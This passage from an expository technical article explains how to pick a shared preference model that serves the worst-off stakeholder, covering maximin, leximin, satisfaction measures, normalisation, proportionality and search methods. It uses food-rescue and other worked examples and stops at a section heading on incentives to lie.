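# Choosing a consensus preference model for the worst-off agent, and testing whether it is proportional

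## Background on preference models, maximin and fair division

412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that passes donated food on to organisations such as food pantries. Hundreds of organisations could receive any given donation, so someone has to choose each time. Those with a stake in the choice include representatives of donors and recipients, the volunteers who deliver the food, and the nonprofit's employees. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), a paper on automating such choices, puts their number at a few dozen. They may well want different things. A volunteer may mind a long drive more than a pantry manager does, and a donor may care most about reaching poor districts. Nobody can convene them all for every donation, so they need one rule for deciding future cases on everyone's behalf.

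The same problem arises wherever one rule makes decisions for several agents, meaning any people, groups or systems whose preferences the rule has to serve. Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, can infer such a rule from examples of what an agent prefers, but agents who disagree still need a principle for deciding whose preferences prevail. Under one such principle, the maximin criterion, the best rule is the one under which the least-satisfied agent does as well as possible. The chosen rule can also be tested for proportionality, which requires that each of n agents get at least 1/n of what it would get if it alone decided. This test comes from fair division, the mathematical study of how to split goods among people with different tastes.

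### Learning a preference model from comparisons

A comparison records which of two options an agent prefers, such as pantry A over pantry B for a given donation. Comparisons are easier to collect than precise numerical scores, which is why they have become a central tool for training language models (*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, 2026). *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reuses food-rescue data in which 19 stakeholders each made 45 comparisons between organisations with seven recorded features: size, access, income, poverty, last donation, total donations and distance.

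Forty-five answers cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs, since even 300 recipients make 44,850 of them. A preference model is a rule, learned from comparisons like these, that gives the preferred option in any pair, including pairs the agent never saw. To learn one, a modeller chooses a family of rules and searches it for the rule that agrees with as many of the agent's comparisons as possible.

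*Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (2019) distinguishes utility functions, which evaluate single options, from preference relations, which compare two. A model that uses a utility function scores each option and prefers the one with the higher score, so it cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles can occur in a model that compares pairs directly.

People do not always answer the same question the same way, so modellers often treat choices as partly random. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, each option has a positive strength p, and the agent picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the agent picks A with probability 3/4. Learning means finding the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Real comparisons need not follow from hidden scores like these, as *What Does Preference Learning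 Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* stresses, and when they do not, a scoring model can only approximate them.

The accuracy of an agent's preference model depends heavily on how many queries the agent answers. Many of the food-rescue stakeholders answered as many as 100 queries, and *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* reports that their individual models were roughly 90% accurate. The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, collected millions of comparisons but only 13 per respondent. Models of single respondents therefore have low accuracy, according to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023).

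### Four kinds of preference model

Suppose three yes-or-no attributes describe every pantry: whether it serves a poor district, whether it is near, and whether it is large. Pantry A serves a poor district but is far away and small. Pantry B is near and large but serves a better-off district.

A lexicographic model consists of an order of importance among the attributes and a preferred value for each. The first attribute in the order on which two options differ is the only one that decides between them. If poverty comes first, A wins despite B's two advantages. Liu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes*, study a more flexible version, a tree in which the next attribute may depend on the values of the earlier ones. Their example is a car buyer who looks first at body type, then at the make of a minivan, the price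 of a sedan or the transmission of a sports car. This buyer prefers a medium-priced Ford sedan to an expensive Honda sedan because of the price, whatever their transmissions.

Liu and Truszczynski also show how to learn such a tree quickly. Their procedure picks the attribute that decides the most comparisons correctly, removes every comparison that attribute decides, rightly or wrongly, and repeats with the rest. Across twelve data sets, their trees and voting collections of trees typically decided more than 85% of new comparisons correctly, and in some cases 95%. They created the data sets by converting standard classification problems (wines, mushrooms, credit approval) into comparisons, so the results are better evidence about the learning method than about human preferences.

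A ranked set of preference formulas is a list of conditions, ordered from best to worst. Each condition may combine attributes with "and", "or" and "not". Huelsman (2024), in *Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives*, defines an option's rank as the position of the first condition it meets; options that meet none come last. For example, an agent's first condition might be "poor district and near", and the second "large and near, or small and far". Pantries A and B both fail the first condition and meet the second, so they tie. A large pantry far away meets neither condition, even in a poor district, so it ranks below both.

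A linear scoring rule multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results. With a weight of 3 for poverty and 2 each for nearness and size, A scores 3 on poverty alone, and B scores 4 on nearness and size. If the weight for poverty rises to 5, A wins by 5 to 4. In practice, the modeller subtracts B's features from A's, multiplies each difference by its weight and sums the results. A positive total means that A scores higher. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) uses a list of such weights for each food-rescue stakeholder, learned from that person's comparisons.

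A neural network passes the attributes through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the network predicts more of the comparisons correctly. For example, suppose L is 1 for a large pantry and 0 for a small one, and N is 1 for a near pantry and 0 for a far one. One unit computes L + N − 1 and another computes 1 − L − N. Each replaces a negative total with zero, and the score is the sum of the two results. A large near pantry and a small far one each score 1, and the other two combinations score 0.

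No linear rule on the same attributes can represent that last preference, for large pantries nearby and small ones far away, because size would need a positive weight among near pantries and a negative weight among far ones. Linear rules can, however, reproduce every lexicographic model over yes-or-no attributes. For three attributes, weights of 4, 2 and 1 work because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. Huelsman and Truszczynski (2022), in *Relating Preference Languages By Their Expressive Power*, developed a formal relation for such cases, called subsumption, based on the preference orders that each representation can express. More expressive models can overfit, matching chance patterns in their examples. Liu and Truszczynski found that their quick procedure sometimes predicted new comparisons better than the tree that best fit the old ones.

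### One model for several agents

A consensus model is one preference model used on behalf of all the agents. It is chosen from a model class, such as all linear scoring rules. The simplest way to get a consensus model is to pool all the agents' comparisons, ignoring who made each one. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman and colleagues wanted the algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients to reflect public views about priority, so they pooled every survey respondent's comparisons and estimated a single set of Bradley-Terry scores. In a simulated exchange, their revised algorithm matched significantly more of the higher-scoring patient profiles and fewer of the lower-scoring ones. But because pooling gives every comparison the same weight, a small minority whose answers run against the rest will have little effect on the scores.

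An alternative to a consensus model is virtual democracy, in which each agent keeps its own model and every decision is made by a vote over the models' predicted preferences. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* favours this approach in the hope of a fairer outcome, though its Moral Machine experiment had to use one model per country instead of one per respondent. A consensus model has the practical advantage that agents can inspect a single rule before it is used, provided the rule is readable. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, use logic to define a middle ground between stakeholders who state preferences such as saving one adult and one child over saving two adults.

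In *The Role of Model Selection in Preference Learning*, Huelsman and Truszczynski (2021) compared lexicographic models, preference formulas, ranked sets of preference formulas, and neural networks, but not linear scoring rules. They asked how "universal" each representation is, meaning whether it performs well for agents with a wide range of preference orders. Ranked sets of formulas and neural networks showed good potential for learning both a single agent's preferences and a model of a group's consensus preferences. The result for groups is useful when choosing a model class, because a class that is too narrow may contain no model acceptable to all the agents. It leaves open how to choose a model within the class when every model disappoints at least one agent.

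### Satisfaction, maximin and leximin

That choice needs a measure. Satisfaction is how well a model serves an agent, and in its basic form it is the fraction of the agent's comparisons that the model decides as the agent would. Suppose that three agents have made 20 comparisons each and that the model class contains three models:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
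| Model X | 95% | 95% | 35% | 75% | 35% |
| Model Y | 80% | 60% | 60% | 67% | 60% |
| Model Z | 70% | 65% | 60% | 65% | 60% |

Maximising average satisfaction selects model X, under which agent 3 loses 13 of 20 comparisons, more than it would expect to lose by coin toss. Maximin selects the model with the highest minimum satisfaction across agents. This rules out X and leaves Y and Z tied at a minimum of 60%. Leximin breaks maximin ties by comparing the second-lowest satisfaction, then the third-lowest, and so on. It selects Z, whose second-lowest satisfaction is 65%, compared with 60% for Y, although Y has the higher average.

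Economists describe the same contrast as one between utilitarian and egalitarian welfare. Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that the utilitarian sum ranks an outcome worth 101 to one agent and 0 to another above an outcome worth 50 to each.

Maximin compares models only by the satisfaction of the worst-off agent, so it ranks a model with satisfactions of 10%, 70% and 80% equal to one with 10%, 30% and 50%. If the agent at 10% were instead at 90% under both models, maximin would rank the first model higher, even though that agent would still be equally satisfied under both. Endriss uses an example of this form to show that maximin violates separability, the requirement that an agent who fares equally well under two options should not affect their ranking. Leximin satisfies separability, and it never selects a model if another in the class would serve some agent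 better and no agent worse.

Leximin, however, sets no limit on how much the other agents may lose. It will raise the worst-off agent from 10% to 11% even if everyone else falls from 90% to 12%. Anyone who finds this trade absurd has a reason to reconsider the average, or to consider a compromise such as the Nash criterion, which multiplies the agents' utilities. The product ranks utilities of 4 and 4 above 2 and 6, although their sums are equal, and it still rewards a high total.

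Comparing the worst-off agents under different models also assumes that a given level of satisfaction means the same for every agent. Endriss points out that multiplying one agent's utilities by a constant can change who is worst off, and therefore which option is the egalitarian choice. Satisfaction measured as a fraction of comparisons at least has the same scale, from 0 to 1, for every agent. But an agent whose preferences the model class cannot express will score low under every model in the class. Normalised satisfaction adjusts for this by dividing the agent's satisfaction by the most that the agent could get from any model in the class.

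### The proportional share in the division of goods

A maximin model makes the worst-off agent's utility as high as the available models allow, but that utility may still be low. Judging whether it is requires a benchmark that does not depend on which models are available. Fair division has long used proportionality as such a benchmark. When n agents divide a cake, the division is proportional if each agent values its own part at no less than 1/n of the whole, or u(own part) ≥ u(whole)/n, where u is that agent's own measure of value. Agents can sometimes all get more than this. If a cake is half chocolate and half lemon, and one of two agents values only the chocolate while the other values only the lemon, each can get a part it values as much as the whole cake.

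The moving-knife procedure shows why every agent can always get a proportional share of a cake. A knife moves slowly across the cake, and the first agent to call "stop" takes the piece cut so far and leaves. An agent who calls as soon as it values the piece at 1/n receives exactly its share. The remaining agents value that piece at no more than 1/n, so they think at least (n − 1)/n of the cake's value is left for n − 1 agents, and the procedure repeats. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2020), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, call the proportional share the "weakest and least controversial test of fairness" in the cake-cutting literature.

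The guarantee assumes that the cake can be cut anywhere and that the values of separate pieces add up. If the only good is one book and two agents want it, one of them gets nothing. Endriss adds that the proportionality test may be too easy to be of interest when goods are worth less together than apart, and may often be impossible to pass when they are worth more together. For example, two agents can't both benefit from sharing out one pair of shoes, because neither has any use for a single shoe.

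Goods in these models are private, so each agent receives a part that nobody else uses. A consensus model cannot be divided this way because each of its decisions applies to everyone. The decision to send a donation to pantry A is the same decision for the volunteer, the donor and the manager of pantry B. Differences in taste make a cake easier to divide, as with the chocolate and the lemon, but they make a shared model harder to agree on. If two agents answer every comparison alike, one model can satisfy both completely, and a guarantee of one half is far too weak. If they answer every comparison in opposite ways, a model that satisfies one of them to a degree s satisfies the other to a degree 1 − s, and if there is only one comparison, no model can give both of them one half.

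## Measuring how well a model serves an agent

One measure of an agent's satisfaction is the fraction of comparisons that the model decides as the agent would. Other measures weight each comparison by its importance, use a utility learned from the comparisons, divide the agent's result by the best one the agent could get, or rank the outcome among all possible outcomes. Maximin can select a different model depending on the measure used.

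### Counting comparisons

The basic measure uses only recorded choices, so nobody has to estimate how strongly an agent feels.

An agent's measured satisfaction depends on which comparisons the agents answered. Suppose two agents agree on 80 of 100 comparisons and disagree on the other 20. A model that always matches agent 1's preferences gives agent 2 a satisfaction of 80%, although agent 2 loses every contested decision. If the sample contained only the contested comparisons, agent 2's satisfaction would be 0%. The Moral Machine experiment in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* had this problem. Countries had very similar preferences over randomly drawn options, so the experiment used options on which they disagreed.

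A comparison also forces the agent to choose. A pantry manager who is torn between two recipients still has to name one, and if the model picks the other, that counts as a failure. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explores the intuition that forced choices miss important parts of what people value, by modeling one person with several, possibly conflicting, priorities.

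### Weighting comparisons by their stakes

A simple count also treats trivial and vital decisions alike. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two language models that answer the same three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A provides 99.6% of the total improvement.

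If w(j) is the importance of comparison j to an agent, the weighted satisfaction is

satisfaction = (sum of w(j) over the comparisons decided as the agent would) / (sum of w(j) over all comparisons).

Choice frequencies cannot supply these weights. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to a spelling mistake and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same size. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs. The five reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than only choosing the better one. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained only on choices. The test favours the model trained on amounts, but the result suggests that the answers were more than noise.

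The amounts were hypothetical, and richer people can offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between people by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. Dividing by the total, as in the formula above, has a similar effect. An agent gains nothing by multiplying every amount by ten, but it can still gain by exaggerating the importance of the comparisons it expects to lose. Both adjustments also erase real differences in how much people care, so a volunteer whose working week depends on the decisions counts no more than a donor who hardly cares.

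### Why learned utilities have no common scale

A learned utility might seem to capture strength of preference without any extra questions. If u is the logarithm of an option's Bradley-Terry strength, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Only the difference between two options' utilities matters, so adding 5 to all of an agent's utilities changes nothing observable. The data therefore do not fix a zero point. They do fix a unit, but it measures only how consistently the agent chooses. A difference of 1 means that the agent picks the option with the higher utility 73% of the time.

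Suppose two volunteers hold identical opinions, but one answers carefully and the other in a hurry. We can represent this by multiplying the difference u(A) − u(B) by a consistency factor k, which is 2 for the careful volunteer and 0.5 for the hurried one. When the true difference is 1, they pick the better option 88% and 62% of the time. Fitting a model without k to those rates gives utility differences of 2 and 0.5. If every agent's worst option is set to zero, the hurried volunteer appears to get a quarter as much utility as the careful one from every outcome, so maximin gives the hurried volunteer priority because of their careless answers.

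Including k does not solve the problem by itself, because doubling k and halving all the utilities leaves every probability unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets consistency vary with a person's characteristics, and calls it a challenge to estimate consistency and utility together.

Some systems compare learned utilities between people anyway. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) predicts how much each member of a group would agree with a draft statement, then combines the predictions into one welfare score. It assumes "for simplicity" that the predictions are comparable between people. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) learns utilities from pairwise votes and combines them with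 a rule that can favour the average or the worst-off agent. The rule sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives each a weight ρ times the previous weight. With ρ = 1 the result is the average, and as ρ approaches 0 it approaches the minimum. Unless ρ is 1, the rule needs a common scale even to sort the agents.

A common scale has to come from something outside the agents' preferences. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines one through a transformation that adds t units of some good to any outcome. If the transformation raises every agent's utility by exactly t, their utilities share a unit. In food rescue, the good could be a shorter drive. Dividing each stakeholder's weights by their weight for distance would then express every score in kilometres saved. The method fails for anyone whose weight for distance is zero, and a different good would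 give a different scale.

For preferences over gambles, Caradonna and Raines show that several familiar ways of combining utilities differ only in their choice of unit. One adds up utilities after rescaling each agent's to run from 0 to 1, and another is the Nash criterion. Rescaling is therefore one defensible choice among several. A common unit does not fix each agent's zero point. The zero points don't affect how outcomes rank by total utility, because adding a constant to one agent's utility changes every total by the same amount. But maximin compares utility levels, so it needs a common zero as well.

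### Normalised satisfaction

Suppose that the best attainable utility is 10 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, and that the worst is 0 for both. The choice is between two outcomes:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Lowest utility | Lowest normalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome one | 4 (40% of best) | 0.6 (60% of best) | 0.6 | 40% |
| Outcome two | 5 (50% of best) | 0.5 (50% of best) | 0.5 | 50% |

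Maximin on the raw utilities picks outcome one, because agent 2 has the lower utility under both outcomes and gets more from outcome one. After normalisation, agent 1 is worst off under outcome one, and maximin picks outcome two.

Normalisation should remove the tenfold difference in scale if the learning method produced it by accident. But if agent 2 really can get only a tenth as much from any decision, normalisation moves utility from the agent who has less to the one who has more.

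Dividing by the best attainable utility removes the arbitrary unit of an agent's utility scale but not its arbitrary zero. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) removes both with the formula (u − worst) / (best − worst). The worst value, like the best, can change which outcome maximin selects. If agent 2's worst attainable utility were 0.4 instead of 0, its normalised utility would be 1/3 under outcome one and 1/6 under outcome two, and maximin would return to outcome one.

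The same issue arises when satisfaction is measured as a fraction of comparisons. Ties aside, reversing the sign of every weight in a linear scoring rule reverses all its decisions, so if the best such rule gives an agent 60%, the worst gives it 40%. At a satisfaction of 50%, this agent gets 83% of its best result but is only halfway between its worst and its best. Dividing by the best result alone can therefore make an agent look well served when the model class fits it badly.

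Normalisation also makes the result depend on options that nobody chooses. Adding a third outcome to the table, worth 2 to agent 2 and nothing to agent 1, raises agent 2's best utility to 2. Agent 2's normalised utility then falls to 30% under outcome one and 25% under outcome two. Maximin switches from outcome two to outcome one, although neither outcome has changed.

### Ranking an outcome among all the possible ones

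A rank needs no unit or zero point. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) compares an agent's bundle of goods with the bundles the agent would get from random allocations. This comparison requires only the agent's ranking of bundles.

Alamdari and colleagues apply this idea to shared decisions. In their setting, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and each agent has a reward function that scores the results. Watching how an agent behaves can reveal a reward function that explains the behaviour, but multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant gives another that explains it equally well. They therefore measure satisfaction as the fraction of all policies that the agent finds no better than the chosen one:

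satisfaction = (volume of the policies with no higher expected reward for the agent) / (volume of all policies).

Policies can be measured by volume because each one corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often each action occurs in each situation. Together the points fill a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Changing the scale or zero of the reward function doesn't change the order of the policies, so the fraction stays the same. The max-quantile rule applies maximin to ranks by picking the policy whose lowest fraction across agents is highest.

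The polytope's centre of gravity is a policy that gives every agent a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many agents there are. This follows from Grünbaum's theorem that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. For example, suppose there is one situation with three actions, and each of three agents objects to a different action. The policy that takes each action a third of the time gives every agent a rank of (2/3)², or 44%. Any other policy takes some action more than a third of the time and gives the agent who objects to it a lower rank. As agents and actions are added in the same pattern, the highest rank that can be guaranteed to every agent falls towards 1/e.

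The guarantee relies on mixing actions at random. If five agents must share one of five fixed models, and each agent ranks a different model last, every choice gives one of them a rank of 1/5.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can check only one warehouse at a time. The agents cared about different warehouses, and a random factor scaled each agent's penalties. The Gini index measures inequality, and ranges from 0 when everyone fares equally well to nearly 1 when one agent gets nearly everything. With five agents who each cared about a different warehouse, maximin on raw rewards produced a Gini index of 0.29, compared with 0.02 for the max-quantile rule. With ten agents who cared about random sets of warehouses, the figures were 0.21 and 0.06.

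These results confirm that arbitrary scales can distort maximin's choice of model. They are weaker evidence that ranks work better than normalisation, because the simulation did not include maximin on normalised rewards and used normalised rewards to calculate the index.

Ranks discard strength of preference. If an agent values one model highly and finds all the rest nearly worthless, its second choice still ranks close to the top. Ranks also depend on how the alternatives are counted. If an agent finds 50 of 100 models no better than the chosen one, adding 100 copies of a model it likes less than the chosen one raises the chosen model's rank from 50% to 75%. This is a practical concern for linear scoring rules, since many different sets of weights make the same decisions.

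Estimating a rank is fairly easy, however, because random sampling gives a good approximation, as *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (2026) observes of allocations. A sample of 10,000 models gives a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

### Learned models as stand-ins for agents

A preference model learned for each agent can predict that agent's preferences on comparisons the agent never answered. Measured satisfaction is then the consensus model's agreement with these predictions, which may differ from its agreement with the agent's actual preferences.

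Suppose that agent i's stand-in errs on a fraction e_i of comparisons, and that the consensus model agrees with the stand-in on a fraction a of the same comparisons. Wherever the consensus model agrees with the stand-in and the stand-in is right, the consensus model also agrees with the agent. At worst, all the stand-in's errors fall among the comparisons on which the two models agree. Removing them gives

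agreement with the agent ≥ a − e_i.

The table applies this bound to a consensus model that agrees with every stand-in 80% of the time. The first row uses the food-rescue models' accuracy of about 90%. The other rows use results from *P-GenRM* (2026), a system that predicts which of two chatbot responses a particular user prefers.

| Data from each agent | Error of the stand-in | Guaranteed agreement |
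|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 food-rescue comparisons | about 10% | about 70% |
| Three chatbot comparisons | 27.3% | 52.7% |
| Two chatbot comparisons | 35.4% | 44.6% |
| One chatbot comparison | 40.2% | 39.8% |

Maximin treats the four agents here as equally satisfied, but the guarantees are much weaker for those with little data, and worse than chance for two of them. A fourth chatbot comparison did not improve accuracy further, leaving it at 72.5%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar ceiling of 70–75% for leading models that predict individual users' preferences without a user profile. When the models were given the criteria each user cared about, accuracy rose to 98–99%, so most of the error seems to come from missing information about the person.

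The bound describes the worst case. If the stand-in's errors are unrelated to where the two models disagree, the expected agreement is a(1 − e_i) + (1 − a)e_i. For the last row of the table, this gives 56%, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 39.8%.

One could apply maximin to the guarantees a − e_i instead of to a. For example, suppose two agents have stand-ins with errors of 10% and 40%. A model that agrees with each stand-in 80% of the time guarantees the agents 70% and 40%. A second model that agrees with the first stand-in 65% of the time and the second 95% guarantees both agents 55%. The second model has the higher minimum, so maximin on the guarantees would select it. But if the stand-ins' errors are unrelated to the models' disagreements with them, choosing the second model raises the second agent's expected agreement only from 56% to 59% and lowers the first agent's from 74%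 to 62%. The gain is small because much of the extra agreement with a poor stand-in is agreement with its mistakes.

### Unequal accuracy across users

The lowest satisfaction does not show how the other agents fare, so researchers also measure inequality. In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) use several measures from the economics of income. They calculate the gap between the best- and worst-served users, the Gini index and the Kuznets ratio, as well as the largest error for any user, which maximin would minimise. The Kuznets ratio divides the total for the top 20% of users by the total for the bottom 20%.

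They tested these measures on three tasks. Pick-a-Pic contains users' choices between two computer-generated images. AI-EDI-Space contains 22 people's judgements of photographs of public spaces in Montreal. Jester contains users' ratings of 100 jokes, and they selected 1,000 users with widely differing tastes.

| Task and method | Average result | Largest gap | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, users with over 20 test comparisons | 65.4% correct | 92 points | 0.08 |
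| AI-EDI-Space, normalised scores | 51.1% correct | 6.6 points | 0.009 |
| Jester, normalised scores | squared error 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Jester, Mehestan scaling | squared error 0.89 | 2.19 | 0.10 |

On Pick-a-Pic, the Gini index is low even though at least one user had an accuracy of 8% or less, because the index is based on all users and a few extreme accuracies have little effect on it. Including users with few test comparisons widens the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy to 100 points, but a user with a single comparison can only score 0% or 100%. The minimum across many users with few comparisons therefore partly reflects luck. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* reports satisfaction at the 25th percentile, which is less sensitive to a few extreme results.

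Gowaikar and colleagues found no clear relation on Pick-a-Pic between a user's number of training examples and the accuracy for that user. This does not contradict the bound for stand-ins, because a single model served all the users and could learn about each from the others. On Jester, every selected user had rated every joke, so unequal amounts of data cannot explain the inequality there.

AI-EDI-Space has the most equal results, but the model was right only about half the time. The Gini index would be zero even if the model served everyone equally badly. The index also depends on which quantity it is calculated from. For two users with accuracies of 90% and 80%, it is 0.03 using accuracy and 0.17 using error.

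On Jester the measures conflict. Mehestan scaling, which adjusts each user's scores using everyone else's, lowered the Gini index from 0.14 to 0.10 and the Kuznets ratio from 4.8 to 2.8. But it also more than tripled the average error and nearly tripled the largest gap. Taken at face value, these errors would rule it out under maximin, because the worst-served user's error was at least 2.19, compared with at most 1.03 (the gap of 0.76 plus the average of 0.27) under ordinary normalisation. However, the two methods rescale the ratings differently, so part of that difference may come from the units of the errors.

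## Finding the model that serves the worst-off agent best

Let F be the model class and s_i(f) the satisfaction of agent i under model f. The maximin model is the solution of

max over f in F of ( min over i of s_i(f) ).

Which agent is worst off depends on the model, so fitting a model to one agent chosen in advance is not enough.

### Ten pairs worked by hand

Three agents have compared the same ten pairs of options. Each pair has a left and a right option, and no option appears in more than one pair. Agent A always prefers left. B prefers right on pairs 1–2 and left on the rest. C prefers right on pairs 1–8 and left on pairs 9–10. The model class contains all 1,024 combinations of answers. For four of these models, the table shows the number of pairs on which the model agrees with each agent.

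| Model | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model (left on every pair) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority model (right on 1–2) | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Right on 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Right on 1–4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The majority model gives the answer that most agents want on each pair, which makes total agreement as high as possible, at 22 out of 30. The model happens to match B's answers on every pair, but it matches C's on only four.

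No model has a minimum above 6. A and C want opposite answers on pairs 1–8, so any model satisfies exactly one of them on each pair, for a total of eight points. They agree on pairs 9–10, which can give each of them two more points. Together they get at most 12, so at least one of them gets 6 or less.

Of the 1,024 models, 55 reach a minimum of 6. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest agreement, then the third. With right on pairs 1–4, the agreements in ascending order are 6, 6 and 8, which beats 6, 6 and 6 because B gains two pairs while A and C lose none. Leximin cannot separate this model from 14 others, including the one with right on pairs 1, 2, 7 and 8, but each agent's total is the same under all 15.

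A narrower model class can lower the minimum. If the only candidates were the agents' own models, maximin would pick B's, with a minimum of 4, because A's model leaves C with 2 and C's model leaves A with 2.

### Methods of search

Enumeration computes every agent's satisfaction under every model and keeps the model with the highest minimum satisfaction. This is easy for ten pairs, but 45 separate pairs allow about 35 trillion combinations of answers. Some structured classes are much smaller. A lexicographic model over seven yes-or-no attributes combines one of 5,040 orders of importance with one of 128 sets of preferred values, so the class has 645,120 models, and a computer can check them all.

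Dynamic programming avoids full enumeration by building the best solution from the best solutions to smaller parts. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, used it to find the lexicographic model that decides the most comparisons correctly. It works for maximizing the number of correct decisions, but it can fail for maximizing the lowest score among the agents, as an example from Bourdache and Perny (2019), in *Active Preference Learning Based on Generalized Gini Functions*, shows. Two agents must share two of three items, which are worth 10, 5 and 0 to one agent and 0, 5 and 10 to the other. The best single item for the worst-off agent is the middle one, which gives each agent 5. The best pair is the other two items, which together give each agent 10, so a method that kept only the best single item would miss it.

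The remedy is to keep every attainable combination of satisfactions instead of only the best one. With three agents and 45 pairs, there are at most 46³ = 97,336 combinations, which is manageable, but with 19 agents there can be nearly as many combinations as models.

General-purpose solvers can handle the problem if it is written as an integer program. Let x_j be 1 if the model chooses right on pair j and 0 if it chooses left. A's agreement is the sum of (1 − x_j) over all ten pairs, and the other agents' agreements are similar sums. The solver maximises a number t, subject to every agent's agreement being at least t. It first lets each x_j be a fraction, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound on t. Then it solves two versions of the problem, one with a chosen x_j fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1, and drops either version if its bound is no higher than the minimum agreement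 of a model already found. For the ten pairs the first bound is 6, so the solver can stop once it finds a model with a minimum of 6.

For linear scoring rules, the solver also chooses the attribute weights, and a 0-or-1 variable for each comparison records whether those weights decide it as the agent would. Bourdache and Perny note that solvers take a few seconds on reasonably large instances of their own problem, which is to choose items for several agents under a weight limit.

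Leximin needs a different objective. One option is to give each agent a penalty of 4^(10 − s), where s is its agreement, and minimise the total. The base must exceed the number of agents, so that one agent at 5 (a penalty of 1,024) outweighs all three agents at 6 (768 in total). The model that is right on pairs 1–4 has a total penalty of 528.

Local search starts from some model and makes small changes as long as they help. Starting from the majority model, switching pair 3 to right changes the agreements from (8, 10, 4) to (7, 9, 5), and switching pair 4 as well gives (6, 8, 6). But a search that reaches right on pairs 1, 3, 4 and 5 gets stuck, because switching any one pair lowers some agent to 5 agreements. To improve further, it has to switch pair 2 to right and pair 3 to left in the same step. Larger steps and repeated starts help, as do genetic algorithms, which keep a population of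 models, recombine them and retain the best. Moussa and Liu found that a genetic algorithm came very close to the true optimum for lexicographic models, though they were fitting one set of comparisons, not maximising the minimum agreement over agents.

Neural networks have too many parameters for any of these methods to be exact. Training can instead give each agent a weight, fit the model to the weighted sum of satisfactions, raise the weight of the worst-off agent, and repeat. In the ten-pair example, equal weights produce the majority model, which leaves C worst off. Once C's weight passes one half, the fitted model is C's own, which leaves A worst off, so A's weight rises. The weights eventually hover around one half for A, zero for B and one half for C.

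No model can have a minimum above 6, because a minimum never exceeds a weighted average and, under these weights, the highest average of A's and C's agreements is 6. But the weights do not identify the maximin model, since every model that chooses left on pairs 9–10 has the same weighted average, including A's own model, whose minimum is 2. Anyone who uses this method has to check the minimum as the method runs, or combine the models found in different rounds into a lottery.

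### Why the problem is hard

Finding the majority model is easy because each pair can be settled separately. Under maximin, the right answer on any one pair depends on which agent is worst off, and that depends on the answers to all the other pairs.

The ten-pair example is a small judgment aggregation problem, in which people's yes-or-no judgments on several issues are combined. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by de Haan that computing maximin outcomes is intractable even when the issues are logically independent, as the ten pairs are. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

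If comparisons have different stakes, the problem is hard even with two agents. Suppose they disagree on five pairs with stakes of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The maximin model has to divide the stakes as evenly as possible, which is the number-partitioning problem, a standard hard problem. Going down the list and always favouring the agent who is behind gives a split of 17 to 13. The best split is 15 to 15, with 8 and 7 on one side and 6, 5 and 4 on the other.

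Linear scoring rules are hard to fit even for one agent, because when no set of weights reproduces all of the agent's comparisons, finding the weights that reproduce the most is intractable in general.

These results describe the worst case, and a solver may easily handle a few dozen agents with a few dozen comparisons each. Unlike neural network training, a solver that runs out of time still gives an upper bound on how well any model could do, along with the best model it found, so users know how far from optimal that model might be.

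### Equal satisfaction and the incentive to lie

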